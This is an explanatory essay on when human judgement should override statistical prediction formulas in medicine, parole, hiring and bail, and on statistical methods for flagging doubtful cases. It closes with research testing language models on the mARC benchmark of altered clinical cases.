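Meehl called a prediction clinical if a person weighs the facts informally, and statistical if a formula or table combines them. Both methods can use the same facts, which can include an expert's impressions if someone records them as ratings.

Some of the formulas were very crude. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners by counting how many of 21 favourable factors each had. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

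Grove and Meehl summarise a meta-analysis of 136 studies that compared formulas with clinicians in predicting health outcomes or human behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies and the clinician in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. A difference of 60% correct against 50%, for example, counted as clear. The 8 studies that favoured the clinician had no obvious feature in common, and neither training nor experience made much difference. In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all of the formula's information and more.

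*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a typical case in which interviewers for the Pennsylvania parole board rated prisoners' prospects and researchers followed the parolees for a year. No rating had a correlation above 0.06 with any outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The interviewers had information on the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules. A formula that used only these three facts reached a correlation of 0.22, which is still weak.

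Dawes and colleagues know of a few medical studies in which doctors predicted better than formulas. In one, a critical care doctor predicted patients' outcomes better than the intensive-care score APACHE II. The doctor had examined the patients and taken their histories, so the comparison doesn't show that people combine facts better than formulas do. A formula that included the doctor's observations might have matched the doctor, and a later version of the score did outperform clinical judgement. But a doctor in this kind of setting could also notice a broken leg. A hospital that has only the existing score needs to know whether its doctors see things that the score omits, and the doctor in this study apparently did.

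In most of these studies, the experts made their own predictions rather than adjusting a formula's. Dawes and colleagues cite a few experiments in which people saw a rule first and could depart from it. In one, people picked the winners of baseball's Most Valuable Player award from pairs of candidates, after being told, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Always following the rule would have given 14 correct answers. Baseball experts and non-experts both averaged fewer than 14, and the experts did worse than the non-experts, apparently because they used the rule less often. Psychologists who received a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis also did worse than the rule.

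Dawes ran a more direct test for exceptions at the University of Oregon, where he wanted to screen applicants to the graduate psychology programme by formula. He told the admissions committee that it would see only applicants who had passed the screen, but he secretly added anyone below the cutoff who seemed to have a strength that grades and test scores did not reflect. His colleagues did not notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to admit, because other applicants had comparable strengths and better scores. The test shows that such strengths rarely changed the committee's decision, but not how the applicants would have done, since none of them enrolled.

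### Whether most overrides must be wrong

Grove and Meehl argue that the 136 studies already imply that most overrides are mistaken. When the outcome is yes or no and the clinician disagrees with the formula, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree in a share d of cases, and the clinician is right in a share h of those, then

clinician's accuracy − formula's accuracy = d × (2h − 1).

Overriding a formula improves a clinician's accuracy over the formula's only if the clinician is right in more than half of the cases where they disagree. Clinicians are rarely more accurate than the formula overall, so they must usually be wrong in at least half of those cases.

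The arithmetic is sound, but as Grove and Meehl point out, not every disagreement comes from a broken leg. Clinicians also disagree with a formula because they weigh the same facts less well, or differently from one day to the next. Suppose a clinician disagrees with the formula in 200 of 1,000 cases. In 20 of these, the clinician has noticed something like a broken leg and is right 18 times. In the other 180, the clinician is just being inconsistent and is right 80 times. The clinician is then right in 98 disagreements and the formula in 102, so the formula is more accurate by 0.4 percentage points across all 1,000 cases. Persuading the clinician to ignore broken legs would widen the gap to 2 points, because only the inconsistent disagreements would remain.

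Grove and Meehl therefore suggest that clinicians follow the formula unless a case is a clear-cut exception. In 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement.

### Rare exceptions and false alarms

Even a judge who is good at spotting exceptions can lower accuracy if exceptions are rare. Suppose 2% of cases are exceptions, and the judge flags 80% of them but also 10% of ordinary cases. Out of 10,000 cases, the judge flags 160 of the 200 exceptions and 980 of the 9,800 ordinary cases, so only 160 of the 1,140 flags, or 14%, are right.

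Whether overriding a formula helps depends on how accurate the person and the formula each are in the flagged cases. Suppose the formula is right in 80% of ordinary cases and 20% of exceptions, while the person is right in 70% of ordinary cases and 90% of exceptions.

| Flagged cases, out of 10,000 | Number flagged | Formula right | Judge right | Change from overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | 160 | 32 | 144 | +112 |
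| Ordinary cases, if the judge flags 10% of them | 980 | 784 | 686 | −98 |
| Ordinary cases, if the judge flags 15% of them | 1,470 | 1,176 | 1,029 | −147 |

Overriding the formula raises accuracy by 0.14 percentage points at a false-flag rate of 10%, breaks even at about 11.4%, and lowers accuracy by 0.35 points at 15%. If exceptions made up 1% of cases instead of 2%, overriding would lower accuracy by 0.43 points even at a false-flag rate of 10%.

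Overriding a formula can be worthwhile even when most flags are wrong. A correct flag gains 0.7 right answers on average and a false one loses only 0.1, so overriding breaks even when one flag in eight is correct. This calculation weights all errors equally, and the break-even point changes if some errors are more serious.

It would be hard for a judge to tell whether their overrides help or hurt. Flagging 15% of ordinary cases instead of 10% is enough to change the answer, and Dawes and colleagues note that clinicians seldom learn systematically how their predictions turned out. People also tend to remember the times when overriding the formula would have prevented a mistake and forget the others.

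The 136 studies are good evidence that clinicians do not beat formulas in general, but they could hardly have detected a real talent for spotting rare exceptions. In the example, a judge who caught the same exceptions with no false flags would add only 1.12 points to overall accuracy, and the meta-analysis would have counted that as a tie.

### Hiring managers

Field studies can measure what happens when people overrule a score in their ordinary work, but some outcomes are missing. An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, and a judge never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. The parole study has the same gap because researchers could follow only the prisoners the board released.

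*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The study measured success mainly by how long workers stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days and the firms spent several weeks training each one. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, reports that testing raised average tenure by about 15%.

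Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow or red applicant while a better-rated one went unhired. They compared managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few, among 445 managers and 91,000 hires, without trying to estimate how the rejected applicants would have done. Workers hired by the managers who made more exceptions left sooner, even after the researchers allowed for the test scores of the applicants available. If managers had departed from the test only when they knew something useful, those who did so more often should have hired better workers.

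This comparison assumes that managers chose to pass over the green applicants, and that those applicants were not unusually weak in ways the test missed. The first assumption could fail because the data do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have made an exception. The second could fail at some sites, where managers would then have had a good reason to pass over green applicants. Hoffman and colleagues ran further analyses to limit both problems. They also checked whether managers were hiring more productive workers who would leave sooner, and found no sign of this in the firms that recorded output, which had about a quarter of the hired workers. Their result concerns managers' exceptions on average, so some individual exceptions may still have been excellent decisions.

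### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) dealt with the missing outcomes more directly. It covered 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

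Judges may override an algorithm simply because they are more lenient than its designers. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 83% of defendants, they compared those decisions with a policy of releasing the 83% with the lowest scores. But the judge had detained some of the people this policy would release, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released.

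The researchers estimated the missing outcomes using the near-random assignment of judges to cases. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, judges who released 80% saw misconduct in 14% of those they released, and judges who released 90% saw it in 15%. Because the judges had similar defendants, we can extend this trend to a judge who released everyone and estimate a rate of 16%. The researchers repeated this for many scores.

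In one study of judges, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

The result depends heavily on estimates of how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Without those estimates, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But several ways of extending the line produced similar results, as did a more cautious method that extended it only as far as the most lenient judge. The law also allows these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes it harder to argue that they were pursuing another legitimate aim.

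The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the worse judges to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain other defendants whose risk was low.

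A court could not easily use these results to decide which judges should be allowed to override the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues can estimate what share of judges are better than the algorithm, but most of their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify those judges. The judges also had little chance to discover a broken leg. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges seldom asked any questions.

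People's willingness to override also depends on who will be blamed for a mistake. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. This may be because the recommendation protects the judge from blame if the defendant offends again. If so, a judge who suspects that a case is an exception has a reason not to say so when following the recommendation would provide that protection.

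### Doctors who depart from advice

Angelova and colleagues also review research on doctors, which has produced mixed results. Abaluck and colleagues found in 2021 that differences between patients did not justify most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and that many doctors' decisions were no better than random. Their test could account only for differences that researchers can measure, so a doctor who responded to an unrecorded fact might have looked mistaken.

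Finkelstein and colleagues found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients. They may know when a guideline does not fit, but adherence alone does not show whether they were better off. In a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, an algorithm's predictions did not make professional radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information about the case. This is consistent with the older medical studies, in which doctors did best when they had information that the formula lacked.

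### Whether scoring on average decides the result

Recht argues that statistical rules win these contests almost by definition, because researchers score predictions on average. His proof sorts people into groups with identical recorded data x. Let n be the number of people in a group, N the total number of people, q the share of the group who have the outcome, and p the prediction, which must be the same for everyone in the group. If S(p, y) is the penalty for predicting p when the outcome is y, then

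average penalty = Σ_x (n/N) × [q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)].

The best prediction p for each group depends only on the group's rate q and the penalty. If the penalty is the squared error, (p − y)², where y is the outcome, the best prediction is q itself. So no one with the same data can achieve a lower expected penalty than someone who knows the rates and uses them as predictions. Past rates are a good guide to q if the future resembles the past.

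Suppose 100 women have the same entries as Ruth, and 12 of them will have an event. The formula gives each woman a 12% risk, for an average squared error of 0.1056. A doctor who has no further information but raises half of them to 22% and lowers the other half to 2% does worse, with an error of 0.1156. If the doctor has noticed something real, and 11 of the 12 events occur in the half given 22%, the error falls to 0.0956, which is lower than the formula's. Average scoring therefore rewards a doctor who can tell the women apart. The formula is guaranteed to do better only when the doctor has nothing but the recorded data.

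That condition did not hold in most of the 136 studies. The clinicians usually had extra information, yet they seldom predicted better than the formula. Recht's proof also concerns the best possible rule, whereas many of the rules tested were as simple as Burgess's count of favourable factors. The proof does not guarantee that such a simple rule will beat an experienced psychiatrist. The older findings therefore still show that people combine facts poorly in routine predictions.

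The argument is stronger against the claim that the same findings settle the question of exceptions. A table of past rates can't account for a fact that nobody has recorded before, and an average over all cases gives very little weight to the 2% in which such facts matter. Recht adds that rules become outdated as populations change, and that people who constantly defer to a rule may lose their expertise. He also thinks that averages leave out what matters most to the person affected. The example of the two revolvers answers that last point well only when nothing else is known about the person, so it doesn't apply to someone with a broken leg.

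Meehl proposed keeping a separate record of how often clinicians are right when they say that a case is different, which still measures average accuracy but only over the relevant cases. Dawes and colleagues would go further and enter clinicians' judgements into the formula as data. In the example with a 15% false-flag rate, overriding the formula lowered accuracy, but the flags were still informative because the formula was right in about 74% of flagged cases and 80% of the rest. A judge whose overrides lower accuracy may therefore still be worth consulting about which cases need another test.

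## Statistical methods that flag a doubtful case

A computer can also flag a case for another test from the patient's record alone, before the outcome is known. It can measure how far the record lies from the data used to build the model, or rebuild the model many times and check whether the versions agree. It can put a margin around the prediction, wide enough to include the true value at a chosen rate, or learn from past cases when a person predicts better than the model. Each method detects a different kind of doubt, and a patient can be a clear exception without triggering any of them.

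### Distance from the training data

The oldest idea is to flag records that resemble few others in the training data. Checking each variable separately is not enough, because a combination can be odd even when every value in it is ordinary. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this. If x is the patient's list of measurements, μ the averages in the training data and Σ the table of variances and covariances, then

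d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

For two variables, with z₁ and z₂ the patient's values in standard deviations from the average and r their correlation, this becomes

d² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²).

Suppose the upper and lower blood pressure readings have a correlation of 0.8. One new patient is two standard deviations above average on both. Another is two above on the upper reading and two below on the lower one. Individually, their readings are equally unusual, but the Mahalanobis distance, d, is 2.1 for the first patient and 6.3 for the second. If the readings follow a normal distribution, about 11% of training patients have a d at least as large as the first patient's, and practically none have one as large as the second's. The genetic distance used for polygenic scores is a similar measure, but it uses straight-line distance. Other methods estimate the density of the training data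 and flag records in sparse regions. Another approach is to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record and reconstructs it, and flag records that it reconstructs badly.

A doctor mostly wants to know whether the model is wrong about the patient, rather than whether the patient is unusual. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs for which its answer is correct. A perfect monitor would flag every input outside that scope and no others. Because the scope depends on the model, replacing the model can change which patients need a flag, even though no patient has become more or less unusual.

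Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, studied 44,837 patients from three Dutch intensive care units. They built models to predict readmission or death within seven days of leaving intensive care, and used autoencoders to score how unusual each patient was. Every model's AUC fell among the 1% of patients with the highest scores, but the score was less informative over the rest of the range. At the university hospital, the hospital's own model did worse as patients became more unusual, while the models from elsewhere performed at a lower but fairly steady level.

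A model trained on similar patients can still overestimate their risk by more than a model that was not. About 2.2% of the heart surgery patients at the university hospital died or returned to intensive care. The model from Maasstad, a hospital that does no heart surgery, gave them an average risk of 6.0%. The model from OLVG, a hospital that had treated thousands of such patients, gave them 8.5%. OLVG's model ranked the patients by risk somewhat better, but its risk estimates were further off, and no measure of distance from its training data would have predicted this.

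Distance can also produce false alarms, since a patient may be unusual in ways that don't matter to the forecast. Lu and Ishwaran (2026), in *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority*, try to avoid this by measuring distance only on variables that matter for prediction. To find them, they fit a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, and drop one condition at a time from the trees' rules to see which variables change the outcome. In their tests, the method did especially well when a few influential variables had shifted slightly. But it could miss exceptions like Ruth's. If hardly anyone in the training data had familial hypercholesterolaemia, a field for it would look useless for prediction, and the method would probably ignore it.

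Methods that rely on a neural network's features can also miss unfamiliar cases. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance, computed on the network's internal features, separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of only 0.54. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so it had not learned the features that do so. They argue that the network's uncertainty is not a substitute, because its confidence can be high when it labels a dog as a cat and low when it classifies a blurry photograph of a cat. They found that larger models and ensembles did not remove the problem.

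Their examples are photographs, but Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in medical imaging. In the benchmark *CURE-OOD*, they tested models that predict cancer survival from CT scans on scans taken with different scanner settings. The predictions got worse, and standard detectors could fail to pick out the unfamiliar scans.

### Rebuilding the model on another sample

A model would have been different if its developers had happened to study other patients. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, explain how to measure this with bootstrapping. The developers draw a new sample of the same size from their own data, picking patients at random and allowing repeats. They build a new model from this sample in the same way as the original, then use the new model to predict every patient's risk. They repeat this at least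 200 times, which gives each patient a range of predicted risks.

Riley and colleagues applied the procedure to 40,830 people who had had a heart attack, 7% of whom died within 30 days. For someone with a predicted risk of 20%, the rebuilt models' predictions ranged from about 15% to 25%. When they repeated the procedure with only 500 of the patients, that range widened to about 0% to 80%. Yet the model built from 500 patients had an AUC of 0.82, slightly higher than the 0.80 of the model built from the full data. When they tested the rebuilt small models on the 500 patients, 95% of the AUCs were between 0.77 and 0.82, so a developer who looked only at the AUC would not have seen how much the individual predictions varied.

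A patient's predicted risk also varies with the type of model. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five types of model to the same 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, using the same six facts about each. The AUCs were all between 0.81 and 0.84, but one patient's predicted risk was 36% with ordinary logistic regression, 37% with a neural network and 3% with a random forest. Some of the disagreement reflects poor calibration, which was worst for the random forest and one other model. But the well-calibrated models also disagreed near the 2% threshold that doctors use to decide on further tests.

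A neural network's prediction for a patient can depend on the random numbers that start its training. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) retrained models 100 times on simulated patients whose true risks they knew. A two-layer network and a logistic regression were about equally accurate overall, but the network's predictions for individual patients varied more. When each training run used a new sample of 500 patients, the middle 95% of predictions for patients with a true risk of 40% to 50% spanned 49 percentage points for the network and 26 for the regression. When the 500 patients stayed the same and only the random numbers changed, the network's predictions still spanned 14 points, while those of the regression, which was fitted by a deterministic method, did not change. Miller and Blume call the variation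 from these two sources comparable, which seems overstated for samples of this size, but 14 points is enough to change a treatment decision.

In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (2025), Riley, Collins and colleagues say the range tends to be wider for people with rare combinations of characteristics. It therefore gives some of the same information as a distance, but in units a doctor can compare with a treatment threshold. Averaging over the rebuilt models can also change the best estimate. In their example, a man would choose a prostate biopsy at a cancer risk of 5% or more. The fitted equation gives him a risk of 5.1%, but the average is 4.7%. They do not recommend showing the range to every patient, because a risk of 30% already expresses uncertainty and a second layer may confuse or frighten people.

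The range narrows as the sample grows, even if the model lacks the right fields, so a narrow range would not rule out a disorder like Ruth's.

### Two hospitals with identical records

The problem can arise with any method. For example, two hospitals, A and B, might record only whether a patient's blood pressure is low on arrival. If patients at B live further away and arrive later in their illness, the records would not include this.

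| Record | Patients at each hospital | Deaths at A | Deaths at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure | 500 | 20 (4%) | 20 (4%) |
| Low blood pressure | 500 | 80 (16%) | 200 (40%) |

A model built at hospital A gives patients with low blood pressure a 16% risk of death, which is right at A but much too low at hospital B. The new patients' records are the same at both hospitals, so any warning calculated only from the model, its training data and those records must also be the same. If it flags 70% of the patients with low blood pressure at B, it also flags 70% of them at A, where the model is right. Adding more fields to the records would not help as long as the two hospitals' records still matched.

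Lu and Ishwaran acknowledge this limit for their own method and all others that use only inputs. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a version of it for prediction sets. More records without outcomes describe the patient population more precisely, but they cannot show how outcomes are distributed within it.

One solution is to collect outcomes at B, and a small number may be enough. Among 50 patients with low blood pressure, the model predicts 8 deaths, while B would see about 20. Another is to use knowledge of the causes. Someone who knows that B's patients arrive late can expect the model to fail there before counting any deaths. Conversely, an analyst can rely on input-based warnings if they can justify assuming that the hospitals differ only in their mix of records and that the same record carries the same risk at both.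 Selection diagrams represent this assumption by leaving out an arrow.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses known outcomes to attach a margin of error to any model's forecast. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the common "split" version. Researchers fit the model on some patients, then record how far its forecast was from the outcome for each patient they set aside. Suppose the model predicts how much a drug will lower blood pressure, 99 patients were set aside, and the researchers want intervals that contain the outcome 90% of the time. They take the 90th smallest of the 99 errors, say 8 mmHg. A new patient's interval is then the forecast plus or minus 8 mmHg.

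The proof is short. If the new patient comes from the same population, her error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, hers included. It is one of the 90 smallest with a probability of 90%, and in that case her interval contains her outcome. In general, with n patients set aside and a permitted miss rate of α, the margin is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest error, and

P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

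where X is the record, Y the outcome and C(X) the interval. This holds for any model, because a bad model simply gets a wide margin, and for any distribution of outcomes. It does require the new patient to be exchangeable with those set aside, so a margin from hospital A has no guarantee at hospital B.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the method returns the set of answers whose predicted probability meets a cutoff based on the patients set aside. A set containing both "dies" and "survives" flags the case as doubtful. But the absence of a flag can mean little when the outcome is rare. If 7% of patients die, a method that answers "survives" for everyone meets a 90% target because it is right 93% of the time, even though it is wrong about every patient who dies.

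The guaranteed probability is an average over patients. Barber and colleagues point out that intervals with 95% coverage could be wrong for every patient under 25, if coverage is high enough among older patients. For example, if 5% of patients are under 25 and the intervals are right for everyone else, the average is exactly 95%.

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) forecast markers of Alzheimer's disease for 400 people in one study and 658 in another. It tested a standard conformal method on 68 combinations of high-risk group, forecasting model and target, and the method fell short of its target in 57. With a single margin for everyone and a target of 90%, the intervals in the smaller study covered 91% of visits by men but only 83% of visits by people with the most severe dementia ratings. The 83% is imprecise because it is based on only 40 visits, but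 the pattern recurred. High-risk groups defined by genes or severity were 6 percentage points short on average, while demographic groups met the target on average.

Separate margins for each group may fix this if each group has enough patients. If four patients are set aside, a margin equal to their largest error covers a fifth patient only 80% of the time, and a 95% target requires at least 19 patients. Separate margins aimed at 95% covered only 58% of visits by people with two copies of a high-risk gene variant. Zhong and colleagues got much closer to their targets by pooling errors across repeated splits of the data and keeping each group's margin at least as large as the general one. For people with severe dementia, coverage rose from 83% to 90%, and the intervals became about twice as wide.

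Averages over hospitals can also hide failures. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) predicted deaths in intensive care from first-day data, using 106,488 records from 82 hospitals and 58,879 patients from six units of another. They set separate cutoffs for patients with and without a particular measurement on record, such as a laboratory test. This reduced the worst group's average distance from the 90% coverage target in all six combinations of dataset and model, typically by about 2 percentage points. Grouping patients by predicted risk did better still in five of the six. But when they examined the 82 hospitals separately, the gain shrank for all three models and became a loss for one. Pooled coverage can meet the 90% target even if coverage is 85% at one hospital and 95% at another.

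### Why no method can promise coverage for each patient

Ruth would like 90% coverage for people with exactly her record. Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every record without assumptions about the distribution of outcomes. If the records include quantities measured so finely that no two people match exactly, any method with this guarantee must return intervals of infinite expected length.

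The proof applies the two-hospital argument to a single patient. It compares our world with a second one that is identical except for people whose records fall in a tiny region around Ruth's, where the outcome is always some extreme value y. If one person in a million falls in that region, a sample of 1,000 people will contain none of them 99.9% of the time. The method then receives the same data in both worlds and gives Ruth the same interval. The interval must contain y with a probability of 90% in the second world, so it must contain y almost as often in ours. Since y could be any number, the interval must contain every number, however absurd, about 90% of the time. For a yes-or-no outcome, the same reasoning shows that the method must include each answer about 90% of the time, and therefore both answers at least about 80% of the time.

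Researchers can avoid this problem by assuming that people with similar records have similar outcomes. Coverage for individual records can then become approximately right as the sample grows. The assumption is often sensible, but it fails for exceptions, whose outcomes differ from those of people with similar records.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, such as 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude method is to use intervals that miss only 0.5% of all patients. Even if all the misses fall in one such subgroup, they amount to at most 5% of it. For normally distributed outcomes, these intervals are 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals. To give the same guarantee for subgroups as small as 1% of the population, they would have to be 78% wider. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better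 than this one.

The proof relies on the requirement that a method cover 95% of patients in every large enough set of records. In a finite list of patients with different records, any set of patients is also a set of records, including the 10% whose outcomes turned out to be the most extreme. The method must therefore cover 95% of even these patients, which only a very wide interval can do.

More useful guarantees are possible if researchers restrict the subgroups. They can list the groups in advance, for example men under 25 and men from 25 to 35, and calibrate each one separately. They can also require coverage among patients whose records are within some distance of the current patient's, as long as those patients make up a large enough share of the population. Barber and colleagues showed that the intervals can then be close to the best of their kind if the collection of groups is simple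 enough for the sample size. As with multicalibration, the guarantee covers only the groups in the collection.

### Deciding when to ask a person

A hospital can act on any of these warnings by passing the doubtful cases to a doctor. The simplest rule is to pass on the cases in which the model is least certain, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) trained models to detect cancer in one collection of lymph-node slides and tested them on another. An ensemble's uncertainty still separated its correct answers from its mistakes, and did so better than a single model's. So warnings based on inputs can work under a real shift, if the shift also makes the model less certain about the cases it affects.

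Lechuga López (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, reports that for models that identify medical conditions from intensive care data, setting aside the uncertain cases could make performance on the remaining ones substantially worse. The models often gave low confidence scores to correct predictions and high scores to wrong ones, especially for less common conditions, and the usual overall measures of performance did not reveal this problem.

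Learned deferral adds information about the person who would take over. In the standard version, which *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) sets out, one function h makes predictions and a second one, the rejector, decides whether to use them. If x is the record, y the truth and m the expert's answer, the rejector should defer when

P(m = y | x) > P(h(x) = y | x).

The developers estimate how well the model and the experts perform from past cases with a known outcome and an expert's answer. A case in which the model is very unsure can stay with the model if experts do even worse on similar cases. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) discusses a two-stage version that keeps an existing model and learns only when to defer, which would suit a hospital that bought its risk score from a supplier.

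The rejector uses only the record, but the expert may have more information, so the rejector can deal with broken legs indirectly by deferring to the expert on groups where they are common. For the invented judge, overriding the formula broke even when one flag in eight was correct. By the same arithmetic, the rejector should send everyone with a given record to the judge if more than one in eight of them are exceptions. If 20% are exceptions, the judge is right about 74% of the group and the formula about 68%, so the rejector sends the whole group to the judge. The judge still has to find the exceptions, because the rejector can't identify them. But if exceptions are spread evenly and make up 2% of every group, the rejector never defers, and the formula still gets four out of five exceptions wrong.

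The comparison also assumes that the expert's skill stays the same. A doctor who now sees mainly deferred cases may get better at them, or may lose their sense of what an ordinary patient looks like. In both cases the rejector would use an outdated estimate of the doctor's skill, and detecting the change would require new cases with known outcomes.

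## Language models and altered patient cases

A language model can take in facts that a risk score has no field for. QRISK3 does not account for Ruth's inherited disorder, but a language model might find it in her doctor's notes. Testing whether the model would then change its answer is hard with real patients, because one patient's outcome rarely shows that a forecast was wrong. Researchers therefore write cases with a known answer. They start with a case that invites a familiar response and include a fact that rules it out, just as the hip cast ruled out Professor X's trip to the cinema.

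The psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments of this kind on people in 1942. His subjects solved a series of water-measuring puzzles, all by the same three-jar method. They then had to measure 20 units with jars that held 23, 49 and 3. Many filled the 49-unit jar and poured off 23, then 3, then 3 again, although they could have filled the 23-unit jar and poured off 3. Persisting with a familiar solution when another suits the case better is called the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

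### A patient with no brain

*Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces the medical abstraction and reasoning corpus (mARC), a set of 100 multiple-choice questions written to provoke this effect in language models. One question describes a lethargic 40-year-old with "Nobrain syndrome", an invented condition in which the patient has no brain. He takes warfarin and aspirin, which make bleeding more likely, and a recording of his brain waves lacks the normal rhythm. In an ordinary exam question, a drowsy patient on blood thinners probably has a brain bleed and needs a scan. This patient cannot have a brain bleed, so the right answer is to obtain more history. GPT-4o chose plasma and vitamin K, which reverse warfarin, to treat a suspected brain bleed.

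Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* that a brain bleed requires a brain, so this patient, who has none, cannot have a brain bleed. The rule linking blood thinners to bleeding is a default that holds for most patients, so this deduction should override it. This reasoning requires no specialist knowledge, and Kim and colleagues kept only questions that at least two of three physicians thought reasonable for a new medical graduate.

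Some of the other questions have less clear answers. In one, a four-year-old boy has very low blood pressure after a car crash. He was born without a left arm, and his right arm now ends below the elbow. OpenAI's o1 chose to recheck the pressure with a cuff on his forehead, which is impossible. The official answer is to start maintenance fluids, but a doctor might object that such a low pressure in an injured child calls for a rapid infusion.

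### From 50% to 75%

In February 2025 Kim and colleagues reported that the best models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, scored 50% and 48%. Five physicians averaged 66%, and several models did no better than the 20% expected from guessing. A lack of medical knowledge can hardly explain o1's result, because o1 scored 96.5% on Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard, which uses ordinary exam questions. It was still in first place there in April 2026, though Vals AI had stopped testing new models because scores had levelled off near the top.

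By January 2026 the best model on mARC, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 75%. Shidara and colleagues found no significant difference between the physicians and four models: Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast. All four are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and each ran at its highest effort setting. Non-reasoning models still did poorly. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, May 2026) reported an average of 37% on mARC across 61 models, many of them small.

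Shidara and colleagues report a margin of about one point for the 75% score, but this seems to reflect only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions. With just 100 questions, another set of equal difficulty could easily produce a score 8 points higher or lower. The questions have also been public since early 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them. The models probably now perform as well as the physicians on this test, but the test cannot show that they perform better.

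Shidara and colleagues looked separately at the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, on which the physicians averaged 36%. Claude Opus 4.1 was reliably right on 11 of these questions, meaning it answered each correctly in at least 11 of 15 runs. It was reliably wrong on 5 and neither on 4. The top five models were reliably right on 55% to 70% of the questions. Shidara and colleagues suggest that such models may be less prone to the Einstellung effect than people are.

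That inference is weak. If questions are selected because physicians missed them, physicians will have scored badly on them. Suppose that all 100 questions were equally hard and each physician had a 66% chance of answering any of them correctly. By chance alone, a majority of the five would miss about 22 questions, and the five would average about 35% on those. The real figures, 20 questions and 36%, are almost identical. So most of the five may have missed these 20 questions by chance, not because the questions are especially likely to mislead physicians.

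### Whether repeated answers reveal an error

If a model gave unstable answers whenever it missed an exception, a hospital could ask each question several times and send the unstable cases to a doctor. Both mARC studies tested this idea by running every question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days to vary the wording without changing the medical problem. They treated agreement between the answers as the model's confidence.

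In early 2025, agreement among a model's repeated answers was a poor guide to whether they were correct. The best models' answers agreed far more often than they were right, and smaller models were even more overconfident. A year later, newer models were better calibrated, and Shidara and colleagues consider agreement informative enough to help decide which cases a model should not answer. But Claude Opus 4.1 was still wrong in at least 11 of 15 runs on a quarter of the questions that most physicians missed. If it mostly repeated the same wrong answer, agreement would not have revealed the errors.

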